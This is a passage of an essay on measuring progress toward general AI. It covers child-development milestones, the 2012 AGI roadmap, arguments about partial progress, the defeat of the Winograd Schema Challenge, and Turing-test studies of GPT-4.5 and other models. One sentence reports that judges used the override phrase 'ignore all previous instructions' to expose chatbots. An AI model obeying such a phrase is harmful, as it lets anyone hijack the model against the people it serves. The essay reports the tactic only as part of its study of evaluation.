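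HAL's success at the 15- and 18-month milestones was poor evidence that it would reach the later ones. A child who speaks like an 18-month-old will almost certainly go on to speak like a four-year-old, because whatever drives the child's development is already at work. HAL had reached the same level by a different method, and nobody knew how far that method could take it.

Dunietz correctly predicted that computers would talk naturally, but his prediction was about a decade early. The language models that eventually did so resemble HAL in that they predict the next symbol, work with chunks of characters, and have developers who use rewards to adjust their replies, although nobody raised them from infancy by talking to them.

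### The baby Turing test

In the mid-1980s, the linguist Barbara Partee proposed a stricter test for a child machine, which she called the baby Turing test. The machine must start with no particular language and learn whatever language the adults around it speak, "with no more explicit instruction than a human child gets" (quoted in Kolonin, 2020, *Controlled Language and Baby Turing Test for General Conversational Intelligence*). She thought this test was harder than the ordinary Turing test.

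HAL met the condition of starting without a language, but it was corrected letter by letter, which no parent does with a child. Language models also break the spirit of the rule, because they read far more words than a child hears. A child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). Developers routinely train models on trillions of words, and even one trillion is 25,000 times 40 million.

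Partee's rule specifies where the machine starts and how much help it gets, as well as what it must output. This rules out prepared replies like ELIZA's, which a rule about output alone can't do.

Kolonin turned the idea into a practical procedure for his own software. Each trial starts by confirming that the program lacks a skill. In one example, the tester asks for Alan Turing's date of birth, which the program can't give. The tester tells it that people have birth dates, gives it Turing's, and asks again. The program passes if it now answers correctly. The tester also reruns all the earlier dialogues to check that the program hasn't forgotten anything.

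The opening question is a good precaution because a program with a stored answer fails it. But Kolonin made the test much easier in other respects. He replaced English with a small artificial language that has no ambiguous words. For each new skill, his developers also reworked the program until the dialogue came out as planned, so much of the progress came from their changes rather than from the program's own learning.

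### Preschool, school and a cup of coffee

HAL's milestones covered only language. Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, wanted to test more of what small children do. In *AGI Intelligence Testing*, Goertzel (2008) argued that people would easily recognise human-level AGI once it existed, but that judging progress on the way there was "a much subtler matter". He proposed enrolling advanced systems in online courses and younger ones in a preschool. *AGI Preschool* (Bugaj and Goertzel, 2009) described such a preschool as a virtual world, modelled loosely on real preschools, where people could teach and test a system. Goertzel also wrote notes on whether the main IQ test for preschoolers would suit such systems.

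A larger group met at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap for the whole field, which Adams and colleagues, Goertzel among them, published in 2012. As a practical goal, they adopted the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's suggestion that human-level AI would be able to learn most of the jobs people do for pay, and they did not try to define general intelligence precisely. They then mapped the path from a newborn to that goal on two axes taken from psychologists.

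The side of the map shows Jean Piaget's four stages of child development, from bottom to top. Up to about the age of two, infants learn to perceive, to move and to look for hidden objects. From two to six, children can form mental pictures and use language but can't combine their ideas logically. From six to adolescence they master numbers and classes of objects, and after that they can reason about hypothetical cases.

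Lev Vygotsky's ideas appear along the bottom and describe what a child gains from other people. Children first think aloud and later silently. With help, they can do slightly harder tasks than they could alone. They also inherit tools such as books and calculators, which shape how they think. Adams and colleagues saw the two theories as partial descriptions of the same process.

The map includes seven scenarios. The table combines the two versions of the preschool, one for a virtual character and one for a robot.

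| Scenario | What the system does | How people would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learns many games, some unknown to its developers, from picture, sound and controller alone | Its scores and the time it takes to learn |
| Preschool (two versions) | Plays and learns with blocks, balls, conversation and acting | Variants of the tests psychologists give young children |
| Reading | Works through the grade-school reading curriculum, beginning with picture books | The assessments schoolchildren take |
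| Stories and scenes | Watches a film and retells it in words, or turns a story into scenes | Comparison with children given the same material |
| High school | Joins a real class as a character on a screen | Academic progress, and surveys of its classmates |
| Coffee | Enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee | Whether it serves coffee to the householder's taste |

The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever pass it. The robot has to knock, explain why it has come, find the kitchen, work out how to use the equipment and serve the coffee in another room. The householder, who has no connection with the robot's builders, may answer its questions but may not physically help. Adams and colleagues thought that most ten-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in different homes. They also thought the test would be very hard to cheat,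 because no one could program every movement for every kitchen in advance.

They gave sample tasks for several of the scenarios. In the virtual preschool, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the tester asks the system where Sam thinks the ball is. The right answer is the red box, and a system can give it reliably only if it keeps Sam's belief separate from the facts. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and most children pass it from about age four. In the robot preschool, a teacher moves the robot's body into a position, lets it stand normally again, and asks it to repeat the position. The coffee robot should realise that it can use a drip pot without its lid but not a percolator.

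### Milestones without an order

Adams and colleagues listed fourteen areas of competence, including perception, memory, planning, emotion and social interaction, but declined to put them in order. Some researchers start with seeing and moving and hope to add language later, while others start with language and logic, so any official order would favour one approach over the others.

Leaving the milestones unordered was wise. The roadmap listed deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units, and a branch of robotics as examples of approaches that teach perception and movement before language. Yet language models, which use deep learning, learned to hold a conversation without first learning to see or grasp anything. But the lack of an order also removes much of the appeal of using childhood as a model, because reaching one milestone gives little idea of how far away the others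 are.

Adams and colleagues offered a rule of thumb instead of an order. A system that does well on tasks covering 25% of the areas, in several of the scenarios, has made interesting progress. At 50% its creators could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could claim to be almost there. With fourteen areas, those thresholds are about four, seven and thirteen. Adams and colleagues admitted that the rule is imprecise and that somebody might cover the list by bundling separate narrow programs. The rule also counts every area equally, although physical skill in strangers' kitchens, for example, might take longer to achieve than the other thirteen areas together.

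Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, object to counting tasks at all. They argue that if a hundred tasks are too few to make a system general, a hundred and one are too few as well, so a general system must handle an unlimited number of tasks that nobody defined in advance. This argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. But it is a reminder that the roadmap's percentages are shares of a list that Adams and colleagues wrote and themselves called intuitive. Peng and colleagues would instead put the system in a simulated world that can generate new tasks indefinitely, with five levels of milestones. Their approach borrows partly from the way psychologists test infants, which combines set tests with face-to-face contact.

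### Skills in a non-human order

Age norms work for children because their abilities tend to arrive together. If a girl can say where Sam will look for the ball, a psychologist can safely assume she knows that a hidden toy still exists, but the same assumption may be false for a machine.

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, turned twelve classic experiments on children into written questions for LaMDA, one of Google's language models. They ran each experiment ten times and scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant that LaMDA did as well as a child. They also changed names and objects because LaMDA's training text had described the original experiments, and in early trials it cited the published papers.

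| Kind of ability | LaMDA's average score (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | 4.33 |
| Perception of objects and actions | 2.91 |
| Understanding what others believe | 2.86 |
| Working out causes | 1.34 |

LaMDA scored perfectly on a task about preferring characters who help others, but only 1.64 on keeping track of objects added or removed behind a curtain, which five-month-old babies can do. In another task, participants work out which objects set off an unfamiliar machine, and the experimenters give those objects an invented name. LaMDA once identified one as a bright blue wig.

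LaMDA is long out of date, and the comparison with children wasn't entirely fair. Babies can't answer questions, so some of the original experiments measured how long they looked at a scene. Kosoy and colleagues had to describe the scene in words and ask LaMDA about it, which is a different task. But that difference doesn't fully explain the uneven scores, because LaMDA did worst on the experiments about causes, where the children were old enough to talk.

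Newer models are uneven too. Children usually grasp that people want different things before they grasp that people know different things, and they learn to reason about false beliefs and complex emotions later still. *CogToM* (2026) tested language models on tasks that follow this order and found a "developmental inversion" in many of the models. They did relatively well on sophisticated reasoning but had trouble with simpler questions that depend on what somebody can see.

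*Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence* tries to give a machine a "cognitive age". Peng, He and colleagues (2026) collected data on children and built eight household tasks in a virtual home, such as packing a suitcase and tidying a desk, suited to five- and six-year-olds. They connected four models from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to a simulated body. The models scored close to 30 points out of 100 on simple tasks, such as understanding what a button does, and did worse at puzzles and cleaning a room. They did much better on tasks that depended on language, such as choosing a present.

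Peng and colleagues describe a sequence in which a system first acquires the general abilities of a child under six, then specialises in fields such as mathematics or Go, and finally works in the real world. They allow for some movement back and forth between the first two stages. The models they tested had developed in nearly the opposite order: they could already write programs and pass professional exams but couldn't tidy a desk. A single cognitive age for such a system would average very different ages and describe none of its abilities. The individual tasks remain useful because anyone can see whether a system has completed one, such as tidying a desk.

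Researchers can also assign a machine an age or stage based on how it writes, but this means even less, because a model trained on text by adults picks up an adult style early. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) found that larger and newer models generally wrote text that ranked at higher stages of psychological development than text from smaller and older ones. The paper denies that this gives the models developmental stages in the human sense.

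Perhaps models would develop more like children if they learned from the same language. Several experiments in 2026 tested parts of this idea. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) trained models on different kinds of text and tracked how well they learned grammar and the meanings of verbs. Models trained on speech to children got well ahead on verb meanings before their grammar caught up. In models trained on Wikipedia and other written text, the two improved together. The order in which a model acquires abilities therefore depends partly on its training text.

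However, training on speech to children did not make the models learn as children do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* reports that children learn more from each additional stretch of language than from the one before. The models did not speed up in this way, even when they learned from speech to children. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which models learn words helps predict when children learn them. The order did not improve predictions that already accounted for each word's frequency, concreteness and part of speech.

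## Why partial progress is hard to measure

Goertzel helped write the 2012 roadmap, but a year earlier he had suggested a reason why such lists of milestones might not work. In the blog post *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) observed that researchers broadly accept several tests for finished human-level AGI, such as passing the Turing test or getting through university as a robot student, but have no accepted way to tell whether a system is 25% or 50% of the way there. Some researchers think a system could make coffee in a stranger's house, or answer questions about a story, only if it were far along the path to general AI. Others think a narrow program could do these things. The only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time to build such a program.

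If Goertzel and Wigmore are right that the difficulty is permanent, staged definitions would be hard to apply, because people might recognise general AI when it arrived but have no way of recognising the stages before it.

### The argument from missing parts

Their argument runs like this:

1. With limited computing power, human-level intelligence needs many parts that work closely together.
2. A system with only some of those parts can do very little.
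3. For any single task, somebody can write a simpler special-purpose program that does better than the incomplete system.
4. Therefore any test of intermediate progress will favour special-purpose programs over unfinished general ones.

Goertzel calls the cooperation between parts "cognitive synergy". His *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes a mind with several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and past experiences, each with its own way of creating knowledge. Each of these methods runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described and needs the others to overcome it. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) summarises synergy as processes helping one another when they get stuck.

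Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the argument with an imaginary system that has human-level intelligence when all ten of its parts are present. With eight parts it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it may "hardly do anything at all". They don't claim that there really are ten parts, or that only one set of parts would work.

Suppose one team has built six of the ten parts and enters its robot in the coffee test. The robot can see the kitchen and make plans, but it can't learn how an unfamiliar machine works, so it never serves coffee. A second team has written a program that knows the fifty most popular coffee machines and searches cupboards in a fixed order. Its robot succeeds in seven houses out of ten. The second team wins easily, although its robot can do nothing else and its method brings it no closer to general AI. The first team then adds the remaining four parts, and its robot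 can make coffee, read stories and learn a job. A funder who relied on the test scores would have wrongly chosen the second team.

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that researchers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two thirds of an AGI system may be no more use than two thirds of a brain. But a team whose design will never work would also score zero. If the argument is right, a low score can't show that a project has failed, and outsiders can't tell a promising project from a hopeless one until somebody finishes. The argument helps researchers who have little to show, though Goertzel and Wigmore deny that they wanted to avoid testing and say they would celebrate a good measure.

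They also say they have proved nothing. Their evidence that special-purpose programs will do better is mostly their own experience with OpenCog, a system Goertzel was building from interacting parts. Making a component work closely with the others took more effort than making a similar one to work alone. This is plausible because each part has to handle the others' output, but the evidence comes from one design. The 2017 formal model defined synergy, in the hope that theorems could be proved from the definition.

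The claim that an incomplete system does little is the easiest to attack. A reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment replied that damage to one small area of the brain can cause a very specific problem, which suggests that a brain can lose one part and keep most of its abilities. The reader added that planning depends on many areas working together, which supports Goertzel and Wigmore. Evolution is a bigger difficulty for the claim, because human intelligence developed from simpler minds that all had to be good enough to find food and avoid predators. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who largely agreed with the post, suggested that evolution had found an unusual region of possible designs in which small changes bring small improvements. He therefore wanted to stay as close as possible to the human design. If such a region exists, at least one route to general intelligence has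 useful stages.

### Many tasks, and tasks nobody expects

Russell Wallace suggested on a mailing list measuring progress with many tests instead of one. He pointed out that the G in AGI stands for "general", so excelling at a single test shows little about what else a system can do.

Partial progress is hard to measure because a programmer can do well on many tests by bundling special-purpose programs together. A "switch statement" checks what kind of input has arrived and runs the matching piece of code, so a big enough one could identify the test and run a program written for it. Such a system might still be very useful, but adding more programs would not bring it closer to general intelligence. Goertzel expected a "grab-bag of specialized programs" to beat a true AGI project on average across many tasks until the project was rather advanced. Testers also have to decide how much each task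 counts, and different weights would put different systems first.

Adams and colleagues require a system to take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, which a bundle can't do. The system may change its own structure as it develops, but its programmers may not restructure it. Adams and colleagues give the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving it to health care would have taken significant reprogramming, which they compare to operating on a person's brain before every new kind of job.

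Testers can check whether a system is more than a set of narrow programs joined by a switch statement, without looking inside it, by giving it secret tasks of very different kinds and watching it learn. A switch statement can't handle a task its programmer didn't foresee. Goertzel thought such a test might work, though it would be complicated to run, and Chollet's ARC puzzles apply a similar idea. But Goertzel also predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on the test until they reached a critical level of completeness, when their abilities would jump. He called this the "AGI Sputnik Moment". If he was right, the test would be hard to game but would show almost no progress before the jump.

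Loosemore proposed looking at how a system acquired its skills. For a robot that could make coffee, he would want to see a record of it learning simpler skills first. Goertzel answered that a programmer could install every skill at the start and have the system reveal them gradually, as if it were learning them. That would work only if the programmer knew which skills the testers would look for, so a learning history is good evidence only in combination with unannounced tasks.

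The remaining option is to accept rough evidence. Goertzel agreed that researchers who are confident in one approach can measure progress along it, because they know which parts they have finished. He thought it was hard to find a measure that relied only on what the system can do and would also convince people who doubted the approach. But a milestone can be useful without giving an exact percentage. A system that handles twenty unrelated tasks without special preparation is probably more general than one that handles five, even if nobody can say what fraction of the way to general AI either has come.

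### What language models did to the argument

Language models test the claim that unfinished systems do little, since they improved in public for years while still falling well short of people in some respects. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores AI systems on them with tests adapted from ones designed for people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 was plainly useful despite a serious weakness in storing long-term memories. Goertzel and Wigmore's example implies that a system with that score, lacking something as basic as long-term memory, would be nearly helpless, although their ten parts are not the same as these ten domains.

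Goertzel raised the same problem when a reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a text-compression contest, as a measure of progress that nobody could game. A program can compress text further if it is better at predicting what comes next. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by tweaking existing compressors, and that a human-like mind might do very well, but that progress between those extremes "may not be feasible". Language models, which learn by predicting the next word, have since made much of that intermediate progress.

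Goertzel and Wigmore's argument could still hold if language models are a dead end, because their gains would then never have been partial progress toward general AI. This is possible. Adams and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design that meets some requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the rest. But that warning concerns systems that do well on intermediate tests and then get stuck, which is different from what Goertzel and Wigmore argue.

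A better defence is that the parts of a language model improved together. Goertzel and Wigmore allow for systems without distinct parts, whose underlying qualities vary continuously. Suppose, for example, that a task needs ten abilities and that the chance of success is the product of their reliabilities.

| Reliability of each of the ten abilities | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
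| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task needs ten abilities and one is missing altogether, the chance of success is zero however good the other nine are. But if all ten improve at once, the chance rises smoothly, slowly at first and then quickly. General intelligence could therefore depend on many cooperating parts and still develop through measurable stages. The gradual gains of language models are compatible with synergy, but they refute the idea that synergy must hide all progress until the end. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise treats intelligence as continuous and many-sided, but criticizes existing tests for not covering the full breadth of human abilities and for lacking solid comparisons with people.

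### The trophy and the suitcase

The Winograd Schema Challenge shows why partial progress is hard to measure. Researchers designed it carefully, AI systems failed it and later passed it, and researchers then wrote an account of what had gone wrong. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) describes it in full. They disliked the Turing test because the machine has to pretend to be somebody and can use jokes to evade questions, as the winners of the Loebner contest did. They wanted questions with one clear answer that any adult speaker of English would find obvious.

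Each question in the Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after an example in the thesis of Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. In his example, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one version and because "they" advocated it in the other.

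A program gets only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, which defeats simple tricks such as always picking the first noun. That trick is right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other, so it averages 50%. Levesque and colleagues also excluded pairs that a program could solve from associations between words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, since pills can't be pregnant. They rejected a sentence in which a race car zooms past a school bus because it is going "so fast", since people often mention race cars and speed together.

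Levesque and colleagues thought that the remaining questions required common sense. The sentence about the trophy does not state that an object fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small, so the reader has to know it. They called the questions "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help much. Their strongest claim was that anything that answered a series of them correctly was very probably thinking "in the full-bodied sense". They chose to defend a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people.

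The challenge even had stages. Researchers could begin with questions suitable for ten-year-olds, such as the one about the trophy, and work up to "university-level" ones like the one about the councilmen. They could also test their systems on a single area, such as physical reasoning.

Some people doubted the challenge from the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that it would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.

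### From guessing to 90 per cent

The only contest took place in July 2016, and Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz reported the results in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. Good schemas are hard to write, so the first round used 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from published books. To win the $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within five points of human performance. Unexpected punctuation in some questions caused problems for one team's programs, so the organisers also scored those programs on a corrected version.

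| Entrant | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dhondt | 45% | – |
| Denis Robert | 32% | – |
| Nicos Issak | 48% | – |
| Quan Liu, program 1 | 47% | 48% |
| Quan Liu, program 2 | 48% | 58% |
| Quan Liu, program 3 | 45% | 58% |

The best programs answered 35 of 60 questions correctly, while people scored above 90%. A program that guessed between two answers each time would get at least 35 right about one time in eight. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, so the programs did badly when the questions changed. No entrant qualified for the second round, which was to use real Winograd schemas.

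Three years later the challenge was over. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), who include Levesque's co-authors and the graduate student who made one of the breakthroughs, tell the story in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. By then, researchers were using a standard set of 273 sentences from the published schemas.

| Year | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
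| 2018 | Language models built for the purpose | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, a language model from Google, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

For comparison, people in one study scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas. WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 similar questions that paid members of the public wrote as a harder replacement for the original challenge. It didn't stay hard for long either, as the best score rose from 79.1% to 91.3% in about two years.

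Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the Winograd Schema Challenge had failed as a test of common sense. Models that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right explanation for it. Another group found that scores dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring and removed unintended clues. Some of the original sentences were also easier than their writers had realised. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A model can guess that "it" means the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

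Those easy sentences explain only a little of the result. A program that solved all 37 of them and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. The criticism of the scoring also applied mainly to models with extra training for the task, as Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 had none, though the text it was trained on may have included the published sentences.

The designers' most important mistake was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. Kocijan and colleagues say they had thought that working out what a pronoun refers to required common sense, but large models could apparently learn enough patterns from text to do it another way. They also advise being careful when a test stands in for something much larger, covering as much of the target ability as possible, and expecting a trade-off between making a test easy to mark and making it conclusive. They did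 not ask for explanations in the test because nobody knew how to grade them, and they think this may have helped models beat it sooner.

The Winograd challenge results contradicted Goertzel and Wigmore's prediction that simple special-purpose programs would beat unfinished general ones on any test. The special-purpose programs scored about as well as guessing, and general language models beat them. Later models of the same kind wrote software and served customers, so passing the challenge was a fairly good sign of broader progress to come. It was a poor sign of common sense, though. In November 2026, agents built on far stronger models were still overlooking the need to collect a child from school.

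### What makes a milestone useful

Shieber compared the first Loebner contest with a prize that had worked. In 1959, when nobody was actively trying to build a human-powered aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure of eight, the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first one to do it. Paul MacCready's team won the prize in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*, flown by Bryan Allen, and by then several other teams were flying substantial distances.

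Shieber gives two reasons for this success. The prize had a clear purpose, to get people working on human-powered flight, and the task lay just beyond what people could already do. Engineers understood aerodynamics, materials and the human body well enough by 1959 that no basic discovery was needed. By contrast, a Paris newspaper offered a prize for flying to Versailles and back when the record for human-powered flight was one metre at a height of ten centimetres, and nobody won it.

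Shieber then imagines a prize founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, for the highest human-powered flight of the year. The first winner has springs on his shoes. With only a year until the next contest, everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the organiser announces that there has been little progress. Yet Leonardo was studying anatomy and the flight of birds, and work of this kind would eventually matter much more than springs. Shieber thought that AI in the 1990s was in the same position, and that any test easy enough for the machines of the day would reward tricks. His conclusion was close to Goertzel and Wigmore's, but he applied it only to a field at an early stage. He recommended that a committee of experts give prizes for important ideas instead.

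The Winograd challenge had a clear purpose, but its designers misjudged how far off a solution was. They thought it "far beyond the current state of the art", but machines solved it within a decade. The Kremer prize also had an advantage that Shieber doesn't dwell on. Nobody could win it without achieving human-powered flight, which was its purpose, whereas working out pronouns, as the Winograd challenge required, is not the same as having common sense.

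Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, proposes a longer list of seven requirements in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*. The table applies them to the Winograd challenge.

| Criterion | What it requires | The Winograd challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Success solves the right problem | No: machines passed without reliable common sense |
| Breadth | Success takes a broad range of problem-solving ability | Partly: many subjects, but always the same task |
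| Specificity | The result is a number | Yes: a percentage |
| Low cost | Testing is inexpensive | Mostly: easy to mark, but Davis could write only three schemas an hour |
| Simplicity | Somebody with a high-school education can understand it | Yes |
| Range | It works for both primitive and advanced systems | No: early systems scored like guessers, and later ones soon reached the human level |
| Task focus | It judges performance, whatever the method | Yes |

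The challenge did well on the requirements that designers can check in advance but failed on fitness, and they discovered this failure only after machines had passed. Rohrer warns that fitness is surprisingly easy to get wrong. In his example, a company that measures employees' well-being by the number of reported injuries could reduce that number to zero by having nobody work.

Rohrer's other requirements can also conflict. One is range, which Goertzel and Wigmore think no single test of general intelligence can have. Another is task focus, which Rohrer wanted so that researchers with rival methods could compare results fairly. But task focus rules out asking how a system learned its skills, which was Loosemore's remedy for gaming. Rohrer advised the field to adopt several useful tests without waiting for one that everybody accepted.

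*Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), by the software engineer Steve Newman, warns against proxy tests, which replace the question people care about with one that is easier to mark. The gap between the two also defeated the Winograd challenge. Chess was used as a proxy for reasoning, and the bar exam for practising law. Both turned out to be unexpectedly easier for machines than the abilities they stood for, because a confined setting allows solutions that don't work outside it. By contrast, progress on self-driving cars, a real-world task, has consistently fallen short of expectations. Newman also warns about flukes. A program called Racter "wrote" a book published in 1984, but the book attracted attention only because a computer had written it.

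Newman therefore prefers milestones taken from real work, such as the share of requested improvements to public software projects that an AI can make by itself. But once machines can handle the easy requests, people will use them to clear those requests, and only the ones that machines can't handle will remain. The measured share would always be close to zero, however good the machines became. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting". He suggests counting the completed requests that AI handled without help, which shows the combined effect of all the AI in use but can't measure any particular system.

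Newman counted only two of his milestones as meeting all his conditions: excelling in the Putnam (a university mathematics competition) and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam is about as narrow as chess, so it has some of the weakness he warns about. Laundry is much harder to fake, but a system without a body would fail it even if it could do every office job.

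## What happened when machines passed as human

### A boy from Odesa

The first widely publicised pass of a Turing test looks like one of Newman's flukes. On 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges typed messages to five programs and to hidden people. A third of the judges took one program, Eugene Goostman, for a human, and Warwick announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

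Warwick took his pass mark, fooling 30% of the judges, from Turing's forecast. PC Therapist had already exceeded that mark in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot was judged human in 59% of 1,334 votes at a festival in 2011. Goostman would have fallen short if two of the ten judges it fooled had decided otherwise, and it had fooled only 29% in a similar contest in 2012.

Critics objected most to Goostman's persona, a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig and a father who was a gynaecologist. Vladimir Veselov, one of its programmers, said a boy that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Like earlier personas, this one gave judges a reason to forgive bad answers. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose right now. When he asked how many legs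 a camel has, and later an ant, it answered "something between 2 and 4" both times.

### Five minutes with one stranger

Ten years later, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego ran a proper experiment, which they preregistered by recording their hypotheses beforehand. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people online and divided them at random into five groups. One group played the human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups talked for five minutes with a single witness, which was GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human, and then said whether they thought it was a person.

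Both GPT models were told to act like a young person who writes briefly, uses slang, makes some spelling mistakes and doesn't take the game very seriously. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. ELIZA was included as a check, because it would also have scored about 50% if judges had simply been guessing.

The figure for GPT-4 was close to what guessing would produce, so Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass. But real people did significantly better than GPT-4, and a judge who talks to only one witness has nothing to compare it with except a general idea of how people behave. A judge who trusts everybody would pass every machine. An earlier online game had the same weakness on a much larger scale. More than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot, and they were right in 60% of their games against bots, according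 to Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*

### Choosing between a person and a machine

In Turing's 1950 game, a judge compares a machine with a person. Judges picked out older language models more than 90% of the time in this version. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in March 2025, reported a different result.

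They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a machine. She could ask anything, in messages of up to 300 characters. After five minutes, or earlier if she liked, she had to say which was human.

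Jones and Bergen gave every language model the news since its training and a short instruction to convince the judge that it was human. Some versions also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges chose each machine over the real person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
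| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges who could not tell a machine from a human would pick the machine as the human half the time. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, Meta's open model, both passed when given a persona. With GPT-4.5, judges were right only 27% of the time, far below the 70% Turing forecast.

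The result for LLaMa is less certain. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its rate was not significantly below 50%, and this rule is easier to satisfy with fewer games because a small sample leaves more uncertainty about the true rate. The undergraduates chose LLaMa as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen had also set a stricter condition in advance, a rate significantly above 50%, and GPT-4.5 with the persona met it in both groups.

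### More human than the humans

Jones and Bergen explain how judges could pick a machine over a real person 73% of the time. A judge compares each witness with her own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit her idea of a person better than a real stranger does. Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. The conversations did differ, but the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the difference, and reversing every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen reply that if two real people played against each other, judges might well prefer one of them most of the time too. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. Software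 might do better than the human judges, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) has turned 557 pairs of conversations from these games into a test for automated judges.

This also means a pass may not last. If people come to associate lower-case slang and noncommittal answers with machines, the persona that won in 2025 will start to lose, even though the model hasn't changed.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried lines such as "ignore all previous instructions", which the first Loebner contest would have forbidden as trickery. These tactics were rare, so it is unclear whether they worked or whether sharper judges happened to use them.

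### Longer, foreign and more personal

One objection is that five minutes is too short. The median conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 new participants, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes and nobody could stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. They exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute games but were no better at identifying the machine.

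Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because the language has relatively little training text and Finns speak quite differently from the way they write formally. In May 2026, 36 judges in Finland questioned a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2, which used a persona that a model had written for itself. Of the judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure for their answers to count.

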